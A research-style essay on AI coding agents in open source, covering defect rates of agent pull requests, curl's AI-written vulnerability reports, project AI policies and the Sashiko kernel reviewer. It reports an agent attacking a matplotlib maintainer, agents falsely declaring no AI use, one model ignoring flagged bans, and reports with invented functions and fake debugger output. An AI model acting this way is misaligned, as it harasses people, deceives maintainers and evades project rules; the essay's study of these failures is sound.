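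In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a similar check on 1,210 merged agent pull requests meant to fix bugs in Python projects. They counted 190 (16%) that introduced at least one new problem. Only 48 of the 1,190 new problems were bugs, but the tool rated most of those at its highest level of severity. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually causes an error as soon as the line runs. Agents that seemed to introduce more problems had mostly written larger changes.

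Neither of these two studies measured people's code in the same way, so they show that flawed agent code gets merged but not that people's code is better. Studies that compared the two disagree. Xia and Miller found 14% more security warnings per line in agents' commits than in people's, and 51% more severe warnings. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern, partly because fewer had passwords or keys written into the code. In that study, projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's, but they reverted Devin's more often. Differences between agents, and in how people use them, may be as large as any general difference between agents and people.

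### What a higher fix rate could mean

For a verified fix to exist, a defect has to pass review, somebody has to notice it, and somebody has to repair it before the study stops looking. If each defective merge gets at most one fix, then:

fix rate = defective share of merged work × share of those defects repaired in time

The defective share of merged work depends on p, the defective share of submissions, and c, the catch rate. The table uses invented values to show three ways to get roughly the gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. In every row, reviewers accept 90% of sound work.

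| Illustration | p | c | Defective share of merges | Repaired within 30 days | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% | 10% | 23% | 2.3% |
| Agents, if they write worse code | 30% | 60% | 16% | 23% | 3.7% |
| Agents, if review is weaker | 20% | 31% | 16% | 23% | 3.7% |
| Agents, if repair is quicker | 20% | 60% | 10% | 37% | 3.7% |

In the last row, users are better off with the agents' code despite its higher fix rate, because the same number of defects are merged and more of them are soon fixed.

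Quicker repair is plausible because the same agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the verified fixes to it. People made 27.4%, and other agents or bots made the rest. Developers usually give agents their tasks, so the agents didn't necessarily notice the defects themselves. But a developer who can hand over a repair in a minute may do it straight away.

Some quick fixes may also be continuations of the original work. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own merged code, and in 14 of them it was continuing the same task or doing the next in a series. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within three days of the merge, compared with six weeks for Copilot.

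Faster fixes alone probably don't explain the gap, though. If people's code had just as many defects and got its fixes later, it should catch up, but in Xia and Miller's data it still hadn't after 180 days. But developers may watch agents' code more closely and so find defects they would miss in a colleague's.

The evidence for weaker review is thin. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed faster, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review, by about 6% for each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. But this estimate covers changes of every kind, not just bug fixes, and its uncertainty interval only narrowly excludes no effect. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they plan their work. Duma and colleagues found that people take part in reviewing agents' code about as often as they do for code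 written by people.

The agents' 69.6% share of repairs is probably too high, because many repairs by people must be missing from the data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which seems to include few by people. Its 5,044 merged human pull requests come to about six per project over half a year. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found more than 200,000 pull requests that they didn't attribute to agents in just 489 Python projects, over a somewhat longer period. In Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's data, which comes from the projects' full histories, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code for any reason. Xia and Miller counted only bug fixes and attributed slightly more than half of the changed lines to people.

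Missing fixes could distort the main comparison too, because people made 89.1% of the verified fixes to people's code. If the dataset contained every fix by an agent but only half of those by people, adding the missing ones would reduce the odds ratio from 1.62 to about 1.1. The actual share missing is unknown, and the 95% interval accounts only for chance, not for missing fixes. The finding that agents' code needs more fixing is therefore less secure than the interval suggests, though Xia and Miller reached a similar result from full project histories.

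### Newer models, and a better test

The agent pull requests in the main comparison date from before July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Xia and Miller's newer comparison with people's code runs to May 2026 and still shows more bug fixing in agents' code, but it combines a year of different models and doesn't report whether the gap was closing. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests that SZZ identified as introducing a bug fell between the second and third quarters of a project's use of agents. Better models could explain the drop, but so could developers learning which tasks to give agents. Bugs in the later pull requests had also had less time to be found. At He and colleagues' company, reverts did not rise up to April 2026, which is mildly reassuring about newer models.

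A better test would look for defects in merged changes instead of waiting for somebody to run into them. Researchers could take a random sample of agents' and people's merges from the same months, matched by task and size, and ask experts to test each one without knowing who wrote it. This would measure the share of merged changes that are defective, so quicker repair couldn't be mistaken for worse code. Researchers could also record when somebody first reported each known defect and when the fix merged, which would show whether agents' defects are found or repaired sooner.

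To tell whether the code was worse or the review was weaker, the experts would also have to test the submissions as they first arrived, including those that maintainers refused. More defects in agents' work before review would mean the code was worse, while equally good work that had more defects after review would mean reviewers had caught fewer of them. GitHub often keeps the earlier versions of a pull request, so much of the material already exists, but somebody would have to pay the experts to examine it.

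## What do curl's security reports show about the cost of checking AI claims?

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and games consoles. People who think they have found a vulnerability in it, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, report it to curl's security team. These experts investigate nearly every report and publish their verdicts. A false report doesn't by itself put a defect into curl, because it is a claim about existing code and not a proposed change. But checking reports takes time from the same few people who review pull requests, and since 2025 AI has written more and more of the reports.

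Outsiders can't see p, the defective share of a project's pull requests. They can nearly see the equivalent share for curl's vulnerability reports because, if the team's verdicts are right, the share it rejects is the share that was wrong. The team also publishes the reports it rejects, and a reporter who disagrees can appeal. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes one appeal to MITRE, which settles disputes about CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It was the first appeal since curl gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers, and MITRE agreed with the team in June 2026.

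### Rewards and the fall in 2025

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Stenberg, the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 by the time it ended in January 2026.

Stenberg says the share of curl's security reports that were confirmed fell from somewhat over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by early July of that year, curl was getting about two reports a week, of which about 5% were real and about 20% were obvious AI slop. The obvious slop can't explain much of the fall, because without it only 5 of every 80 reports, or about 6%, would have been real. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid its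 use better, and that earlier researchers may have already found the easier flaws.

A low share of confirmed reports wasn't new, either. In the bounty's first year, Stenberg counted 112 reports and 6 real security problems. That is also about two reports a week with 5% confirmed, years before people could use chatbots to look for vulnerabilities. A reward can evidently attract many wrong reports without AI.

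### A fake exploit

In May 2025 a user called evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* that curl had a serious flaw in how it handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. According to the report, a malicious server could make streams of data depend on each other in a circle, which would corrupt curl's memory and might let the attacker run code on the victim's computer.

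According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), which covers a talk Stenberg gave in February 2026, the report blamed a function that doesn't exist in curl and included fake output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. The report still looked professional. It named the version of curl tested, gave commands for building the malicious server from real, publicly available software, and included a demonstration of the attack.

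Searching curl's code for the function takes seconds, but a maintainer has to think of doing it. Debugger output is normally good evidence of a crash, so a reader tends to look for the cause instead of questioning whether the crash happened. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report, partly because he was still inexperienced with fakes. Asking the reporter for details often doesn't help, because the reply may also come from a chatbot, as happened at DataFusion.

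### Why rules and bans didn't work

Stenberg tried several ways of discouraging these reports. In an announcement that OSNews quotes, he said that everyone reporting a vulnerability would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the team would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. The question about AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. Anyone who admitted it could expect extra questions testing whether they understood their report, and lying carried little risk because the team had no sure way to tell.

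Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the website curl used for reports, lowers the reputation of people whose reports are rejected, but that matters only to people with a reputation to protect. Public shaming worked to some degree, though presumably not on people using throwaway names. Stenberg decided against charging a fee for each report because handling international payments would be a burden and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

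All these measures had to contend with how easy reporting had become. A 5% chance of $500 is worth $25 on average, which is poor pay for a day spent studying curl's code but good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. Many reporters also believed that AI had found a real problem, so a threat aimed at cheats may not have deterred them.

By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30–70% of submissions, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. Good reports were still arriving. Stenberg (2025) writes in the weekly email *Daniel's week* that nine reports came in during the last full week of 2025 and one was real. That brought the number of vulnerabilities awaiting announcement on January 7 to five. But some of the other reports took a long time to disprove, and the team stopped paying rewards at the end of January.

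### Did ending the rewards help?

When curl ended the rewards, it also moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. On February 4, Stenberg thought the change might not make much difference. He later saw a large drop in reports, but couldn't say whether ending the rewards or changing websites had caused it. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

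Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but the slop didn't come back. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the confirmed share in April at 15–16%, at or slightly above its level before the slop, even though almost every report now involved AI. The move to GitHub therefore can't explain why the slop stayed away. The higher volume also shows that most of the new reporters didn't need payment from curl to file reports, although some may have wanted credit for a published vulnerability.

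Better tools probably explain most of the increase in good reports, because it began while curl was still paying rewards. Stenberg recounts that the first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and the curl team made about 50 fixes from it. In an informal poll Stenberg ran on social media, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were also getting more and better reports in 2026. These projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg also mainly credits better tools.

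It is less clear why the slop disappeared, because the reward does not fully explain why it came. HackerOne's figures show that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no meaningful increase in reports while curl's rose sharply, so a bounty was not enough to cause a flood. It was not necessary either, since an audience member at Stenberg's talk said their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase in bad ones. The reward may still have made curl's flood worse, and removing it may have driven away the careless reporters just as better tools were making the remaining ones more accurate.

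Reporters rarely say which model they used or how they checked its findings, so we also can't separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users. Restoring the reward for a few months would show how much the money mattered, but an overloaded team has no reason to try it.

### When a real bug is a false claim

In May 2026 the team received a scan of curl made with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a much larger batch that the team received in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for open-source projects. The table shows the team's verdicts on the vulnerabilities claimed in each.

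| Verdict | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

The Mythos report described all five of its findings as confirmed. Several members of the curl team spent hours on them and accepted only one, as a minor vulnerability. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already describes. Checking whether a function existed could not have ruled those out, because the code did behave as the report described, and the team had to determine whether that behavior was intended.

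Only 11% of the 45 OSS Scanner claims were real vulnerabilities, but 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Most of the November reports described a real bug and only exaggerated its danger, whereas a false report from 2025 might describe code that didn't exist. The 11% isn't fully comparable with the 15–16% in April, because by November the team had become less willing to call a very unlikely problem a vulnerability.

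In one finding, OSS Scanner reported a vulnerability in curl code that was correct. A maintainer who trusted the other 44 findings and applied the suggested patch without checking it would have introduced that vulnerability.

The most serious finding of the year also came from OSS Scanner, before curl enrolled in the service. On September 15 an Anthropic employee reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2, an older version of the protocol. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The flaw was curl's first high-severity vulnerability in three years. Like the fake report from 2025, the report described a complicated attack involving memory corruption. But it included a packaged environment for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

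The May scan covered the HTTP/2 code and found no errors of this type, so it missed the flaw unless someone introduced the flaw later. Stenberg concluded that month that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. That conclusion now looks premature if applied to Anthropic's tools in general, though he doesn't know which model OSS Scanner uses.

### Fewer reports per flaw, more hours per week

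The confirmed share determines how many reports the team has to read to find one real vulnerability:

reports read per real flaw = 1 / confirmed share

At 15% this is about 7 reports, and at 5% it is 20. In 2025 each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The table assumes three hours. Its number of reports for spring 2026, more than one a day, comes from *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026).

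| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed share | 5% | 15% |
| Reports read per real flaw | 20 | about 7 |
| Hours of checking per real flaw | 60 | 20 |
| Hours of checking per week | 6 | 21 |

The team now does a third as much checking for each real flaw, but three and a half times as much checking each week. The actual weekly increase could be larger or smaller, because the time per report has probably changed. Reports are now often hundreds of lines long, which slows the team down, but they also tend to include a working demonstration of the problem, which saves time. Some are duplicates, because people with similar tools keep finding the same flaws.

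Real reports also create work after they have been checked. The team can close a false report, but if a report is right, somebody has to write a fix, work out which versions of curl are affected, and publish an explanation for users. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Ordinary bugs need fixing too, and 11 from the OSS Scanner batch were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about it.

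In May, Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week and spending most of that time on security reports. The team then refused new reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg writes that the maintainers immediately felt relieved and went back to reviewing waiting pull requests. So the more accurate reports had been taking time away from reviewing new code.

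Since October 26, the team has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This lets attackers read about some flaws before users receive the fix, a risk the team accepts only for flaws below high severity.

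## What rules have projects made, and do they work?

curl's team tried several rules against careless reports, and most of them failed because reporters could lie or open new accounts. Projects have the same difficulty with code, but some now have written policies on how contributors may use AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for policies in 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found 118. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, then searched 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, which gave them 281.

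| | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourage it (first study) or forbid it (second study) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% |

Human involvement usually means that a person must read the code, understand it and be able to explain it. The two studies used different categories and the second included less popular projects, so the rise from 78% to 83.3% doesn't show that projects are relaxing their rules.

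Only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories (12%) had an AI policy. Large organisations seem much more likely to have one. RedMonk, an analyst firm, found 72 formal policies among more than 80 of them. The policies are also very new. In a wider search of 10,000 repositories, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them from 2026. About half had already changed at least once.

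Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, sorted 67 projects with AI rules by their main approach, as of February 2026. Forty allow AI under special conditions such as disclosure. Another 14 refuse AI-written work because they think ordinary review can't deal with its risks. The other 13 mostly hold all code to the same standard, however the contributor produced it. Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the command line, is one of these: "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability."

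### Bans

QEMU, which imitates one kind of computer on another, refuses any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The operating system NetBSD presumes AI-written code to be "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. Both rules were in force in February 2026, and both are about copyright. A model may reproduce code from its training data that the project has no right to distribute. A reviewer can't detect this by reading the code, because a copied function looks like any other, so a project can only try to keep such code from being submitted.

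Most projects that ban AI also have other reasons. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the policies of 209 projects, 42 of which prohibit AI. The sample came partly from a list that includes many projects opposed to AI, so the share with bans isn't typical. The table shows the reasons the 42 gave.

| Reason for the ban | Projects |
|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 |
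| Code quality | 33 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 |
| Contributors can't certify their right to submit the code | 15 |
| Trust and community | 15 |
| Contributors don't learn | 14 |
| Ethics, such as energy use and unpaid training data | 8 |
| Security | 3 |

The programming language Zig had one of the strictest bans as of August 2026: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Zig's maintainers see the time they spend on someone's first pull request as an investment in a person who may become a trusted contributor, but nobody learns from their comments if a model wrote the code.

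If everyone obeyed a ban, it would remove all the defects in AI-written submissions, along with all the good work. But reviewers often can't tell whether AI wrote a change, so a ban mainly stops people who choose to follow it. Suppose a project gets 100 AI-written submissions a month. Careful contributors, who would obey a ban, send 60 of them, 12 of which are defective. Careless contributors, who would ignore it, send the other 40, 24 of which are defective.

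| | Sound | Defective | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 64 | 36 | 36% |
| After the ban | 16 | 24 | 60% |

The ban stops 48 sound submissions, three-quarters of the sound ones, and only 12 defective ones. It could still reduce the number of defects that escape review, because reviewers now have two and a half times as long for each remaining AI-written submission. In a real project, some careful people will also quietly break a ban they consider pointless, and reviewers then lose the chance to learn how they produced the code.

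A ban also gives maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request. In Raskin and colleagues' data, breaking the project's AI policy was the reason maintainers gave most often. Zig went further and moved from GitHub to Codeberg. According to Yang and colleagues, Zig expected "fewer violations" there because GitHub had been promoting AI tools to people reporting bugs.

### Disclosure and a responsible person

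Linux allows AI assistance and asks contributors to credit it. The project recently stopped asking for the model's name, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". Rostedt said he would have looked more closely at Levin's patch if a credit had told him that a model wrote it. GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of tools for planning software with AI, has a disclosure rule to help reviewers decide "how much scrutiny to apply". But most experiments found that an AI label doesn't improve people's reviews, so disclosure on its own may achieve little.

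Projects also disagree about what contributors should disclose and where, so a contributor who follows one project's rules can easily break another's by accident. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, wants an "Assisted-by" line in each commit and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default. Requests, a Python library for web traffic, makes contributors remove lines that list an AI as co-author. Many policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use of AI. Godot defines this threshold more precisely than most and presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial.

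More than four in ten of the 281 policies explicitly hold the human contributor responsible for the submission. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on cloud systems, warns that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. People who expect to explain their code have a reason to check it first, so a smaller share of submissions should be defective. The rule also lets reviewers quickly test whether a contributor understands the change by asking a question about it.

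The test fails if the contributor passes the question to a chatbot. This is probably one reason 27.8% of the policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, while only 13.9% permit it. Robles and German found that several projects that allow disclosed AI-written code, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, prohibit AI-written bug reports. Software tests can catch some faulty code, but curl's team found that an invented bug looks just like a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it.

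Some projects also ask for evidence. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own computers. This helps against people who never ran the tests, but AI can also invent results, as the fake debugger output sent to curl shows. Maintainers can rely on this evidence much more if they can repeat the test.

### Penalties, limits and closed projects

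Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against AI slop in the policies they studied. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91) and banning or blocking people (39). Only three policies limited how many pull requests a person can have open, and three stopped accepting outside submissions.

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, lets contributors use AI if they disclose it. As of August 2026, it also kept a public list of people who had submitted slop. The list blocks them from contributing again, and other projects can use it. This could deter someone who wants a good reputation, but curl's experience suggests that it won't stop people who can open a new account. Mitchell Hashimoto's tool Vouch instead lets a project require an endorsement before someone can contribute. A new account then can't contribute until somebody vouches for it, so the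 requirement also holds back honest newcomers.

DataFusion lets an outside contributor have up to three pull requests open at a time, which would have prevented one account from opening 12 in quick succession. Contributors have to choose which changes matter most to them and finish those before starting others. But DataFusion has also had a surge of new accounts, and a per-account limit doesn't stop a thousand people from opening one pull request each. Jaeger, a tool that tracks requests through large systems, sets its limit specifically for new contributors.

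A project can also refuse pull requests from outsiders. As of February 2026, tldraw, a toolkit for drawing apps, was closing them automatically, which it called "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". GitHub lets projects restrict pull requests to existing collaborators, and PocketBase, which provides ready-made server software for apps, was doing so in August because of AI spam. Outsiders can still propose a fix to PocketBase by opening a discussion with a link to their own modified copy. The maintainers can then use the idea without having a pull request to accept or reject.

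### Agents with nobody responsible

A rule that holds the contributor responsible doesn't work if maintainers can't find the person behind the contribution. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a change from an AI agent, the agent published an attack on the maintainer. A person who did this under their own name would damage their reputation, but an agent has no reputation to protect, and maintainers may not know who is running it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) notes that open source's rules and customs assume a human contributor who is legally answerable for the code and can reply to reviewers.

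Twenty-six of the measures Hora and colleagues counted ban autonomous agents, often in projects that otherwise allow AI. Some projects also address the agents directly. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, recommends instructing agents not to publish anything until a named person approves it. It argues that such an instruction stops an agent from posting, while telling a human to review does not.

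In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou also tested whether agents follow such rules. They found that agents opened the files containing a project's rules in only 3.5% of runs, not counting instruction files that load automatically. Vaughan (2026), in *RepoComplianceBench*, summarises the results for four combinations of agent and model on 106 tasks from 49 projects. The table shows how often the agents complied when the researchers did not hint that there were rules.

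| Rule | Compliance, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% for all four |
| Leave critical steps to a person | 0% for all four |
| Disclose AI use | 17% to 40% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% |

Some agents ticked boxes declaring that the contributor had used no AI, and one credited its work to a different company's model. A maintainer would have been better off with no disclosure than with these false ones.

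The agents often broke rules they hadn't read, but showing them the rules only partly fixed this. When the researchers put the exact rule in the prompt, disclosure rose to about 76% for two of the models. When a checking program flagged violations during the run, disclosure rose to between 81% and 97%. But GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the program had flagged a ban.

Agents seem to follow rules that add a step to a task much more readily than rules that forbid the task, at least when a user has asked for a contribution. This is a problem for Apache's argument, because an instruction not to post forbids the task. Vaughan suggests a setting that makes the user approve every command, which would stop the agent from submitting anything on its own. The four models are from before autumn 2026, and newer ones may comply more often, but a project can't choose which model its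 contributors use.

### Do people follow the rules, and does it help?

A policy can work only if people comply, and for disclosure they often have little reason to. Someone acting purely out of self-interest would disclose only if:

cost of disclosing < chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose disclosing AI use brings two hours of extra questions, while getting caught hiding it wastes ten hours of work. If one person in ten gets caught, hiding it wastes an average of one hour, which is less than the two hours spent on questions after disclosing. A project can change this by being kinder to people who disclose. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI, but its maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect that someone hid it. This gives people a better reason to be honest than curl's extra questions did. But a maintainer whose suspicion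 is mistaken will reject the work of someone who did nothing wrong.

Many people do disclose AI use for other reasons, such as honesty or a wish to help reviewers. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that developers treat crediting AI partly as a way to manage how others see them. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only about one in seven pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. In a mock technical standard for AI contributors, Nesbitt (2026) concedes that every requirement depends on people choosing to disclose AI use.

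Disclosure has nevertheless become much more common. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) examined the repositories behind the most widely used software packages. The share of commits with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Much of the increase came from Claude Code. Commits naming it as co-author rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those naming Copilot went from one to two. People may have used Claude Code more after new models came out in February. Some agents add a co-author line by default, so a tool's settings may affect disclosure more than a project's rules do.

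Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) analysed 385 policies in the main study of what happens after projects adopt one. Hora and colleagues report that, in this study, adopting a policy brought more engagement from maintainers, more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. Rahman and colleagues describe these results more cautiously, as associations. Disclosure was rising quickly anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the same projects would overstate the policy's effect. Projects may also write a policy just when their maintainers start paying more attention to AI.

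Even if policies caused all of these changes, more discussion doesn't necessarily mean reviewers catch more defects. Rahman and colleagues say that code quality also differed, but not whether it improved. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether any of the rules they describe work, and Hora and colleagues leave it to future research to check whether people follow the rules.

The evidence on limits and closures comes mostly from maintainers. curl's July pause gave its maintainers time for pull requests, as expected when a project accepts less work. It is much harder to know what a project loses, because nobody counts the good changes that people never sent.

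### Should maintainers judge the sender?

Under several of these rules, maintainers judge the contributor as well as the code. Robles and German explain why this has become more tempting. A plausible patch used to take effort, so it was a sign that the change might be good and a newcomer might be serious. AI has made such patches easy to produce, but a long record of good work in a project is still hard to fake.

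Judging the sender can also help a team use its limited time better. Suppose a team can read only 20 of the 30 submissions it gets each week. Half come from regular contributors, whose work is sound 90% of the time, and half from newcomers, whose work is sound 50% of the time. If the team picks at random, it will read about 14 sound submissions. If it reads all the regulars' work first, it will read about 16. But it will read only 5 of the 15 newcomers' submissions instead of about 10, so it will learn less about which newcomers do good work.

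Every regular contributor was once a newcomer, so a project that makes it too hard to start may eventually run short of reviewers. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests weren't accepted said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. One-time contributors were already getting fewer pull requests merged than expected in 2025. Factors unrelated to the code can also sway maintainers. In another study Rahman and colleagues cite, acceptance varied with whether people could tell the contributor's gender.

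Trusting the sender can also make reviewers miss mistakes, as Rostedt did with Levin's patch. Ghostty and Polars, a data analysis library, exempt maintainers from their AI rules. The exemption is reasonable if maintainers check their AI-written code well, but reviewers may look less closely at code from someone they trust.

Only 17 of the 209 projects that Robles and German studied explicitly treat new and regular contributors differently. Some of these rules help newcomers. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, labels some easy tasks "good first issues" and bans the use of AI on them. These tasks are rarely urgent and are meant to help newcomers learn the code. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, limits some contributions to problems its maintainers have already agreed to fix. Newcomers can still contribute, but they have to discuss an idea before asking anyone to review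 the code.

Maintainers could also ask outsiders only for bug reports and ideas, and have their own agents write the code. Reviewers would then know who asked for each change and why, and they could stop requesting more when the queue gets too long. Microsoft's .NET team partly works this way, though people still submit changes. In Nesbitt's data, Microsoft's projects for .NET and related software produced more than half of the commits that openly came from an agent.

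They still have to check the code, and a newcomer who only reports bugs gets less practice at writing it. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report*, summarises a study by Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek of 11,097 repositories up to May 2026. After projects adopted agents, newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points, while the total number of human contributors didn't change significantly. The study is about agents in general, and few of these projects are likely to have stopped accepting outside code, so refusing it could have a larger effect.

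## Do AI reviewers catch what people miss?

Even when a project has strict rules, someone still has to check the code that gets past them. Many projects now use an AI reviewer for part of this work. The best-documented is Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel patches.

On March 17, Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI system that reviews Linux kernel changes, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). He and colleagues at Google built it, starting from instructions that the developer Chris Mason had written for AI reviewers, and then transferred the project to the Linux Foundation. Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. Google pays for all the computing, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*.

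### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko gives a language model the patch along with related code and history from the kernel. At launch, the model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* describes the review's eleven stages.

| Stage | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work out the patch's purpose and look for flaws in the overall design |
| 2 | Check that the code matches its description, with nothing missing and no unmentioned side effects |
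| 3 | Trace how the code runs, looking for logic errors and unhandled failures |
| 4 | Check that the code releases memory and other resources correctly |
| 5 | Check for conflicts between pieces of code that run at the same time |
| 6 | Look for security flaws |
| 7 | Check code that controls hardware |
| 8 | Merge duplicate concerns from the first seven stages |
| 9 | Compare concerns with the reasons for dismissing them, and keep those that hold up against the code |
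| 10 | Verify what is left, filter out false alarms and estimate severity |
| 11 | Write the review as an ordinary mailing-list reply |

The second stage looks for the kind of mistake that Levin and Rostedt missed, where a patch drops something that its description doesn't mention. Sashiko also puts a trusted colleague's patch through the same stages as a stranger's. But its results vary from run to run, so it can find a bug once and miss it the next time.

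### A test that people could only fail

A developer who fixes a kernel bug can add a "Fixes:" line naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering any out, and Sashiko found 53.6% of them. A couple of months earlier it had found just over 30%, and the improvement came from better models and instructions. Gushchin notes that some of the bugs, such as tricky build failures, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, so Sashiko will probably never find 100%.

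The Linux Foundation says Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, because all of these bugs had got through human review. That is true, but only because of how the sample was chosen. It contains only bugs that were fixed after they reached the kernel, so it excludes any that reviewers caught first. Human reviewers would score zero on this test whether they normally caught 5% of bugs or 95%. The test doesn't measure the human catch rate, or how many of the bugs that people do catch Sashiko would miss.

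The test does measure how much Sashiko could add to human review. In the earlier example, 9 of the 72 merged submissions were defective. If Sashiko found 53.6% of those 9, about 4 would be left, and the defective share of merged work would fall from 12.5% to about 6%. Because the test used only bugs that people had missed, this estimate doesn't depend on Sashiko and people making unrelated mistakes. It does assume that maintainers act on every correct warning and don't reject good patches because of false ones. The sample also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and those still hidden in the kernel may be harder for Sashiko to find too.

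Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test with the opposite bias in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*. They collected 79 design issues that people had raised when reviewing memory-management patches, and kept only those that led to a change in the merged version. One patch needed to clear old data from a large block of memory, and reviewers suggested a different function that regularly pauses so that other work can run. Both functions clear the memory correctly, and the better choice depends on how the kernel is set up.

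With half marks for partial matches, Sashiko scored 36% on these issues using GPT-5.6 Luna and 51% using DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the best of the four models tested. People would score 100% this time, because the test includes only issues they caught. These scores can't be compared with the 53.6%, since one test used bugs and the other used design choices. Together, though, the tests show that people and Sashiko each catch things the other misses. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 60% of review discussions in this part of the kernel involve at least one design choice.

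### False alarms and other people's bugs

An AI reviewer should be judged on its false alarms as well as the bugs it catches, since one that flagged everything would catch every bug but be useless. The Linux Foundation puts Sashiko's false alarms "well within 20% range" and says most of those are debatable, but it bases this on a limited number of manual checks. Missed bugs eventually get a "Fixes:" line, but nobody keeps a list of kernel changes known to be flawless. Gushchin asked for such a list to help measure false alarms.

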